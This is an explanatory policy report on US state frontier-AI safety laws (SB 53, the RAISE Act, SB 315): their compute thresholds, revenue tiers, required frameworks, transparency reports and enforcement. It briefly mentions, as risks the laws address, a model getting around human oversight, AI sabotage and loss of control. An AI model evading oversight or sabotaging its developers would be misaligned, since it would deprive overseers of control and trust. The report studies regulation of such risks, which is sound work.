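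### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill was also stricter at first. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, started by demanding that developers have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

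Two of the four demands, the audits and the whistleblower protections, were removed before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. MultiState dates their removal to an earlier amendment, and Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing that July, found neither in the bill. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead places both cuts in 2026, probably because Cooley was comparing the final law with an early draft. Bores's office explained that existing New York labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

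Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the RAISE Act. A New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which she signs a bill as passed and legislative leaders agree to change it afterward through a second bill. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its whole text with California's. She and Bores settled on a version that used much of the California text but kept several of his provisions, and she signed the original bill on 19 December 2025.

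Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. They removed the ban on risky releases and adopted the requirements for a frontier AI framework and a transparency report from California's SB 53, along with its definition of catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Cooley, the definition of a frontier model also comes almost word for word from SB 53. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gave its Department of Financial Services broader power to write further rules than any California agency has. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

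| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | From 2030 | No | No | No |
| Specific whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | Yes, without contractors | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
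| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Illinois and the pending bills

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have outside auditors check their compliance. California and New York had both considered this requirement and dropped it. Apart from the audits, SB 315 closely resembles California's SB 53, with the same catastrophic-risk thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage and the same basic timetable for reporting incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the state measures as they stood in June 2026.

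Two other bills were pending at the time. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which Republican Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, also requires audits but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS judged it far from final approval. Massachusetts's S. 2630 follows California more closely and makes audits optional. The legislature had not yet approved it.

### Where did the state model come from?

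The strongest evidence of the 2023 order's influence on state legislation is that three of its numbers reappear in SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same threshold and unit as the order. The bill's definition of a computing cluster also repeated the order's figures for computing power and network speed. Drafters working separately are unlikely to have chosen the same three numbers. Like the order, SB 1047 also relied on guidance from NIST. These similarities and Wiener's own statement leave little doubt that the order was a source for the bill.

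The 2023 order had a less direct influence on the laws that passed. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named three inspirations for SB 53: SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the California Report. It did not name the order, and it traced the 10^26 threshold back only to SB 1047. This omission is weak evidence against the order's influence, because Trump had revoked the order by then and a sponsor had little to gain from citing it. The threshold fairly clearly went from the order to SB 1047 and then to SB 53, and New York's final text took its definition from SB 53.

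The source of SB 53's list of dangers is harder to trace. The order's three examples of dangerous tasks, from weapons to evading human control, all appear in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But OpenAI was already grading its models on much the same subjects in its safety documents, so the state drafters could have taken the list from either source.

The state laws' central duties are to write a safety policy, follow it and publish information. These duties did not come from the order, which required none of them, but companies were already doing some of this voluntarily. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that the required safety protocols overlap with leading developers' "preparedness" and "responsible scaling" policies, in which a company describes levels of risk and what it will do at each. The transparency reports overlap with model cards, the documents that many developers publish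 with a new model. SB 53 lets a developer meet the reporting duty by putting the required information in its model card. The law made this disclosure mandatory, whereas companies had previously been free to decide what to include and whether to publish at all.

Many of these companies had also made promises to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS compared the commitments with six state bills, the European code of practice for general-purpose models and a proposal from Anthropic, and found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework. The Seoul commitments go further than the state laws by including a pledge to hold back models whose risks the signatories judged unacceptable. California and New York both considered writing such a ban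 into law but dropped it.

Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework proposed disclosure rules that legislators at any level of government could apply to the largest developers. Anthropic published it around the time of the main debates over the state bills and said it aimed to inform them. It is therefore hard to tell how much legislators drew from the framework and how much they were already settling on. California did not simply copy it, since SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect their model weights, a subject CSIS was surprised to find missing from Anthropic's text.

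SB 53 most resembles the order in requiring large developers to regularly send Cal OES confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, but the resemblance may be accidental. The July version of the bill required developers to publish their assessments of these risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the switch to confidential summaries among the concessions to the bill's opponents, so industry pressure explains the change better than a wish to restore the federal scheme.

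CSIS offers a different account, in which no single text was the source of the others. It describes a "coevolution" between late 2023 and 2025, with the same people and companies involved in several places at once. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly supported SB 1047 and, soon after its veto, began leading a group that drafted part of the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, was vice chair of another of the code's groups. State legislators coordinated with one another, many of the same advocacy organizations took part in Europe and the United States, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on nearly all the proposals. CSIS still calls the 2023 order the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI, and says the compute threshold in most of the state bills came from it.

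This account fits the safety frameworks well, since companies, governments and researchers were all working on them in the same months and nobody can point to one original. It is less convincing for the laws as a whole. Shared participants show that ideas could have traveled, but not which ones did or in what direction, and the documents show that the compute threshold was copied from one to the next. After September 2025, copying seems to have become the rule. CSIS itself suggests a "lock-in effect", in which SB 53 became the benchmark once it passed and the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved toward it. Illinois then adopted most of the same terms but kept the audits that California had cut.

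## Which developers do the state laws cover, and did the order's compute threshold survive?

The 2023 order's figure of 10^26 operations is now the compute threshold in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under the order, it was to apply only until the Commerce Secretary replaced it. The states dropped the order's other tests for models, added a revenue test for developers, and made the number harder to revise.

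### What makes a model a frontier model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. The 2023 order applied slightly earlier, since it also covered companies that had shown an intent to develop a model but had not begun.

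New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definitions (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). So does the engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, which predates the bill's final passage (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The signed Illinois act has the same compute threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

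| Test | 2023 order | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, general models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training compute, models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Number of parameters | At least tens of billions | No test |
| Dangerous capabilities | In the definition, but not in the interim threshold | No test |
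| Training after the original run | Not mentioned | Counts toward the total |
| Developer's revenue | No test | More than $500 million for the fuller duties |

Dropping the capability test changed little, because the order's interim threshold did not depend on capabilities either. The state laws still list dangerous capabilities in their definition of catastrophic risk, but that list determines which risks large developers must assess, not which models the laws cover.

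The loss of the biological threshold matters more. A model trained on DNA sequences with 5 × 10^24 operations would be at 50 times the order's threshold for such models, but only a twentieth of the states' threshold. Even a DNA model large enough to meet the states' threshold would probably fall outside the state laws, because they cover only foundation models, and a model trained on one kind of data for one kind of task hardly counts as one. The states left out the specialized models that the order had singled out, although biological weapons are among the first dangers listed in their definition of catastrophic risk.

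### Large and small developers

All three laws have two tiers of developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a laboratory that earns nothing itself qualifies if its parent company earned enough. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a start-up could spend a billion dollars of it on one training run without qualifying.

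New York's original bill identified large developers by their spending on compute, but the March 2026 amendments replaced that with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Some later summaries missed the change, including the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (July 2026), which says New York's law requires more than $100 million in compute costs. The amended text has no such condition. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models.

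SB 53 covers frontier developers of any size. Its $500 million annual revenue line determines only which of them have heavier duties, including the frontier AI framework and the summaries of risk assessments. All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model, covering such things as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against employees who raise certain safety concerns. CSIS makes the more common mistake of describing SB 53 as covering only models whose developers have at least $500 million in annual revenue.

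CSIS's description is more accurate on enforcement, because the fines apply only to large frontier developers. The penalty section of SB 53, in the unofficial copy kept by the legal database AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025), begins with "A large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit" a required document. The fines for unreported incidents and false statements also apply only to large developers, as do those in the corresponding sections in New York and in Illinois's engrossed text. A smaller frontier developer that ignores its duties breaks the law but faces none of these fines, though employees in California can still sue it for retaliation.

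### Working out whether a model is covered

A developer can estimate training compute from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) in its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. It takes about two to run the model forward (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

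Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13):

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The model is 20% over the threshold, so all three laws would cover it. The result depends heavily on the model's design, because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate counts only those. If the same trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold.

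The states lost little by dropping the parameter count, because any model over the compute threshold will in practice be large. By the same formula, a model with ten billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than 80 times the data in the example.

Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Some months later, the developer trains it with another 3 × 10^25 operations, perhaps by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. The model now counts as a frontier model only if the two amounts are added together.

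- Counted separately, neither amount exceeds 10^26, and the model stays outside the law.
- Counted together, they come to 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model is a frontier model.

The state laws count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The 2023 order did not specify whether later training counted, so a developer could have argued that only the original run did. BIS's proposed rule would have counted fine-tuning, but it never took effect.

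The state laws have a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intended to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and neither company has. On a plain reading, the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on it.

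The vetoed SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem. In one version that the California State Assembly analyzed, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. None of the three enacted laws has such a rule.

### Who can change the number

The Commerce Secretary could change the 2023 order's thresholds without a vote in Congress. The states wrote the threshold of 10^26 operations into their statutes, so only their legislatures can change it, and state agencies can only advise them.

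California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. It should prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether it will be covered.

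California once considered an arrangement closer to the federal one. The version of SB 1047 that the State Assembly analyzed would have had a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, set the compute threshold from 2027.

From 1 January 2028, the New York Department of Financial Services office that runs the RAISE Act must include any recommended updates to the law in a yearly report (also noted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The office can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. It could perhaps use this power to require more reporting from covered developers, but probably not to cover models below 10^26 operations, since the legislature fixed that number in the definition. In Illinois's engrossed text, the Emergency Management Agency and Office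 of Homeland Security makes its recommendations yearly from 1 January 2029.

These arrangements let elected legislators decide which developers the law covers, but changes are slow because each one requires a new bill. If one state changes its definition alone, companies will lose the common definition they now have across all three states.

### How many models exceed 10^26 operations?

No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The first known to do so was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Three months later, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, extrapolated trends in spending, chip performance and the number of models released each year to project how many would exceed the threshold. It counted only "notable" models, such as those that were highly cited or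 state of the art. Its middle projection was about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The lower and upper projections for 2027 were about 10 and 80.

The known count is far lower. In May 2026 CSIS found three models above 10^26 operations in Epoch's data (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. There does not seem to be a later tally from Epoch, but its undated summary of findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

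Even the figure of three is uncertain. In a list from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. The same list put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10^26, but marked that estimate as speculative. CSIS's count puts GPT-4.5 above the threshold and leaves out Claude Opus 4.

Such disagreements arise because most leading developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch can use the calculation above if it knows a model's parameters and data, or it can multiply the computing power of the chips by the length of the training run. When a developer does not disclose the figures for either method, Epoch estimates the model's compute from how much other models needed to reach similar test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large in the estimate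 for GPT-4.5 would be enough to put the model over the threshold. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so its mid-2025 list has no figure for several of the best-known models of that year.

Training compute is also becoming harder for outsiders to estimate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the most capable systems are now the least transparent, and their developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and training data set sizes, the two numbers used in the calculation.

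On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Some took considerably fewer. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's figures include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by leaving out later training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter replied that because McCandlish said only "most", Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the threshold.

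For Anthropic, at least, the count of models over 10^26 operations is low in large part because its models really are below that threshold. Earlier, it seemed likely that many more models were over it and that outsiders could not tell. That may still be true of OpenAI and Google, but they have not said, so the total is unknown.

The compute threshold also leaves a gap in the state laws. Anthropic counts as a large frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports apply to its frontier models. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations needs no transparency report under any of the three laws, however capable it is. The laws also don't list training compute among the things a report must contain, so the public cannot check whether a model exceeds the threshold. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they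 want to be transparent*, argues that companies already know their models' training compute and could publish it right away.

### Should the threshold stay fixed?

The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 commentary, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis. It predicts that as computing gets cheaper, the threshold will cover hundreds of ordinary models, whose developers will pay for risk assessments and audits that serve no purpose, while better training methods will let developers build dangerous models below the threshold. Developers can also distill a large model into a small one or prune its less useful parts, keeping much of its ability at low cost. The threshold suits reasoning models poorly too, because much of the compute behind their performance is used after training, to answer each question.

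The commentary therefore recommends that Congress have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. It cites the European Union's AI Act as a partial precedent. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk unless its developer shows that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

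So far the evidence supports the worry that the threshold misses models much better than the worry that it covers too many. The commentary cites a projection of over 200 models by 2030, but that projection rests on trends from before mid-2025, and the known count has fallen well behind it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies now use a lot of their compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run. The laws count the compute used to train a model, so they probably exclude these experiments, even though the experiments make the final model better. The article adds that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any other model but was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

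There is still a good case for some kind of compute threshold. A developer knows in advance how much compute it will use, but it can't test a model's capabilities until there is a model to test. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, so a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to put in less effort. A shared number also spares companies from applying a different definition in each state. A draft bill in the House of Representatives uses the same figure.

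Most of these advantages would remain if the compute threshold were lower. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point when California was debating SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

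David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the proposed lower threshold of 10^25 operations. He said on 30 November that it would impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed figure. His objection would be weaker under the state laws than under a single-tier law, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue would still owe only the basic duties.

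A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover some models that are well behind today's frontier. Epoch AI had found 33 models above it by mid-2025, including the original GPT-4 from 2023, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. But the transparency reports are due only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so old models would create little extra work. Large companies that release many mid-sized models would have more to do, but even they can use their existing model cards.

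## What happened to the order's reports on safety tests and safeguards?

The 2023 order made companies send BIS the results of their red-team tests and a description of the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives. State law still requires developers to disclose this kind of information, but in three different documents. Companies publish on their websites a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a transparency report for each new model. They also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of their own models.

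### One developer under SB 53

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in annual revenue, which makes it a large frontier developer. It starts training its first frontier model in January, gives its own engineers access in April and sells the model to customers from September.

The company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, so it needs a published framework from January. In the California Legislature's text, the framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

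1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. having third parties assess the risks and the safeguards;
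6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The word "approaches" gives the company wide discretion. It must describe its approach to using outside testers, for example, but doesn't have to hire any. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

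From April to August, the company uses the model internally and does not have to publish a transparency report on it. That duty starts when the company deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing it with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. During these months, the only regular report covering the model is the internal-use summary, which the company can submit through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

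The company must send Cal OES a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to agree. The duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that has made no assessment may have nothing to send. The 2023 order had the same weakness, since it covered only tests that a company had run. SB 53 partly closes the gap by requiring the company to follow its own framework, including any promise there to make regular assessments.

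The summaries are the closest thing in state law to the order's confidential reports. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send, and expressly allows the state to forward those reports to the federal government. It has neither provision for the summaries, so federal officials may never see them.

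In September the company must publish its transparency report before or when it releases the model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Because the company is a large developer, it must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in the model card, which some developers call a system card.

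### Large developers and the rest

Legal summaries of SB 53 differ on which duties apply to which developers. The opening of Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the duties together as applying to "certain developers". A July 2026 summary in the National Law Review correctly separates large developers from the others but describes them as having to update the framework within 30 days of any material change. Under the statute, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version after it changes the framework itself. The statute divides the duties on safety information as follows.

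| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers |
| No false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results in the transparency report | Large frontier developers |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers |
| Internal-use summaries to Cal OES | Large frontier developers |
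| No false or misleading statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers |

A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore train a model using well over 10^26 operations and publish nothing about its safety tests. Its transparency report might be only half a page long. The 2023 order had no revenue threshold, so it would have required the same company to report any red-team results it had.

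### The same documents in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied the three documents from SB 53 with small changes, some of which could matter.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same subjects | Same wording as SB 53 |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
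| Risk summaries in the transparency report | In any format | In any format | In a machine-readable format |
| Internal-use summaries, if not every three months | The developer sets a reasonable schedule | DFS must agree to the schedule | The state agency apparently must agree |
| Power to share internal-use summaries | Not mentioned | DFS may send them to other government bodies | Not mentioned |

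New York can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document". Because New York State Senate's *S. 8828* includes the words "in detail", the state's Attorney General could argue that a vague framework does not comply. That argument would not be available in California. Most companies will probably write one framework for New York, California and Illinois, so New York's wording could affect the frameworks Californians read. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, because developers operate their models in those states and across the country.

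Illinois's machine-readable format would let researchers use software to collect and compare results from many reports. According to the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text, the format is meant to help verify claims about models. But the results won't be comparable if companies run different tests. The text sets no separate starting date for transparency reports, so that duty seems to begin when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before Illinois requires a framework. During that year, large developers would have to summarize assessments made under a framework that only other states require.

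### What changed from the 2023 order

The order's reports went to one federal agency, which had to keep them secret. Under state law, anyone can read the framework and the transparency reports, and federal officials get the same version as the public.

State law also lets developers give summaries where the order required results. If BIS had asked for specific figures, it could reject an answer that gave only aggregate ones. Suppose a developer gives its model 400 questions about making pathogens, once with safeguards on and once with them off. BIS could have asked for both scores and for the questions the model answered correctly. Under state law, the developer can write in a transparency report that the model stayed below its threshold for biological risk and briefly describe the test.

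The tests also cover somewhat different dangers. Until NIST wrote its guidelines, the order required developers to report any test results on biological weapons but not on chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, while the states' definition of catastrophic risk includes all four. The states' definition is narrower on hacking. The order covered any test of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, but the state laws count a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". A model that helps a human hacker plan and carry out a devastating attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition. So does information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

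The order would eventually have required developers to report on tests that followed NIST's guidelines. The states let each developer choose its own tests and decide what result counts as dangerous. SB 53's preamble calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law makes the reports mandatory without standardizing the tests. A developer has to describe how its framework uses national and international standards, and it could adopt federal guidance that way. Tests for new models go out of date quickly, and a developer can replace them without waiting for an agency. But two companies can both report "low risk" after testing for very different things.

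The timing has also changed. Under BIS's proposed rule, the company in the example would have given notice of its training run before or soon after starting it, and BIS could have asked for test results during the spring. Under the state laws, the public gets its first report on the model in September. The company owes no transparency report on a model it never releases, however heavily its own researchers rely on it. The states require a report on released models by the day of release, whereas the order made companies report on current and planned training but set no deadline tied to release.

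### Redactions and false statements

Companies may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 does not require a company to show the unredacted text to anyone. California's Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to suspect a violation. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted records. Illinois's outside auditors, who start work in 2028, will see the unredacted versions and be able to judge whether the deletions were necessary.

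The rule against false statements covers a company's public comments as well as its required reports. A company would break the rule if its chief executive told an interviewer that a model could not help build a biological weapon, knowing that tests had shown otherwise. The rule also covers misleading statements, so a company might break it by reporting only its favorable results.

Late in the debate, California lawmakers added an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company has to meet both conditions, so one that sincerely called its model safe but had skipped an obvious test could fail the second. The exception protects developers from fines over honest scientific disagreements, which are common in this field, but it makes violations harder to prove.

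BIS relied on its power to compel answers, with penalties for companies that willfully refused. But outsiders could not see the reports, so they could not spot a false one. When a claim about a model is published, customers, rival laboratories and independent testers may notice errors in it when they use the model.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer that breaks a commitment in its framework breaks the law, and the Attorney General can seek a fine. SB 53 doesn't require outside tests, but if a framework promised, for example, that two outside groups would test the safeguards of any model above a certain risk threshold before release, releasing such a model after only one group had tested it would be a violation. The 2023 order made companies describe the measures they had taken but did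 not hold them to any plans.

The company can change its framework, but it has to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. On a literal reading, it could relax a threshold on 1 September, release a model under the new version on 10 September, and publish the change at the end of the month. The transparency report, due by 10 September, would probably reveal part of the change, because it has to summarize the assessments made under the framework.

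When Anthropic published its own framework, it argued that SB 53 keeps developers from quietly abandoning commitments once models become more capable or competition grows. A company can still weaken its policy under the law, but it must announce and justify the change.

The state also has to find out when a company breaks a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the Attorney General will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. This is a serious weakness for promises about internal work, such as who reviews a decision or how often staff test a model. Outsiders can more easily check whether a transparency report exists and contains the required summaries.

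### What Anthropic's documents tell the public

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. It sets out capability tiers for each kind of risk and describes Anthropic's approach to safeguards, how it protects its model weights and how it responds to incidents. Readers can learn which dangers Anthropic tests for and what it plans to do if a model reaches a higher tier. Anthropic's July 2026 account of its commitments adds harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not name.

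Anthropic also keeps an older document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. As of July 2026, the policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in areas such as AI development. The policy and the compliance framework cover partly different risks, so a reader needs both to know how the company handles catastrophic risk. The framework includes cyber offense and nuclear threats, which the policy's thresholds do not cover. Anthropic does not list automated research, which has a threshold in the policy, among the framework's subjects.

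The split affects enforcement. Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed leading developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and urged Anthropic to reverse changes made in version 3.0. If only the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company can revise the Responsible Scaling Policy without following the law's procedure. The Attorney General might decide that the voluntary policy counts too, since the law defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the policy arguably fits. The rule against false statements also applies to what Anthropic says about following the policy.

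OpenAI similarly has two separate frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, including SB 53. According to the company's announcement, its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI (2026)).

Anthropic publishes a system card, or an addendum to one, with each new model family. The cards contain benchmark scores, known limitations, the results of safety evaluations and red-team tests, and some information on training. This goes well beyond SB 53's minimum, which would allow short summaries of the assessments and their results. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report describing the threats it considers, the safeguards in use and its overall judgment of the risk, and explaining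 whether it should continue developing and deploying its models. Independent outside reviewers examine these reports.

The public may therefore learn some of what Anthropic tells Cal OES in its confidential summaries, though outsiders cannot compare those summaries with what Anthropic publishes. It is also hard to tell how much of this disclosure results from the law, because Anthropic had published its scaling policy since 2023 and was already releasing detailed system cards. CSIS found a similar pattern across the state bills, in which the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law and the stricter ones failed.

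### Does publicity make the reports better or blander?

Publication gives more people a chance to catch mistakes and broken promises. Under the 2023 order, few employees would have seen their company's answers to BIS, so most had little way of knowing whether the answers were true. An employee can read a published framework, notice that a promised test never took place and report it. Outside researchers can repeat some of a company's tests once the model is available. Public documents also don't depend on one agency's interest in them, and they remain available after a change of government. When Trump revoked the order, the answers from the 2024 survey stayed in BIS's files, which the public couldn't see.

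The new laws appear to have produced more information. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

The case for confidential filing is that companies write more cautiously when competitors, journalists and lawyers will read their reports. The most useful details are often unsafe to publish, such as which questions got a model to explain a step in making a pathogen, or which safeguard a tester defeated and how. A federal agency could receive those details and pass them to experts on biological weapons. The California Legislature accepted part of this argument when it kept the internal-use summaries secret, based on a finding that publishing them could threaten public safety.

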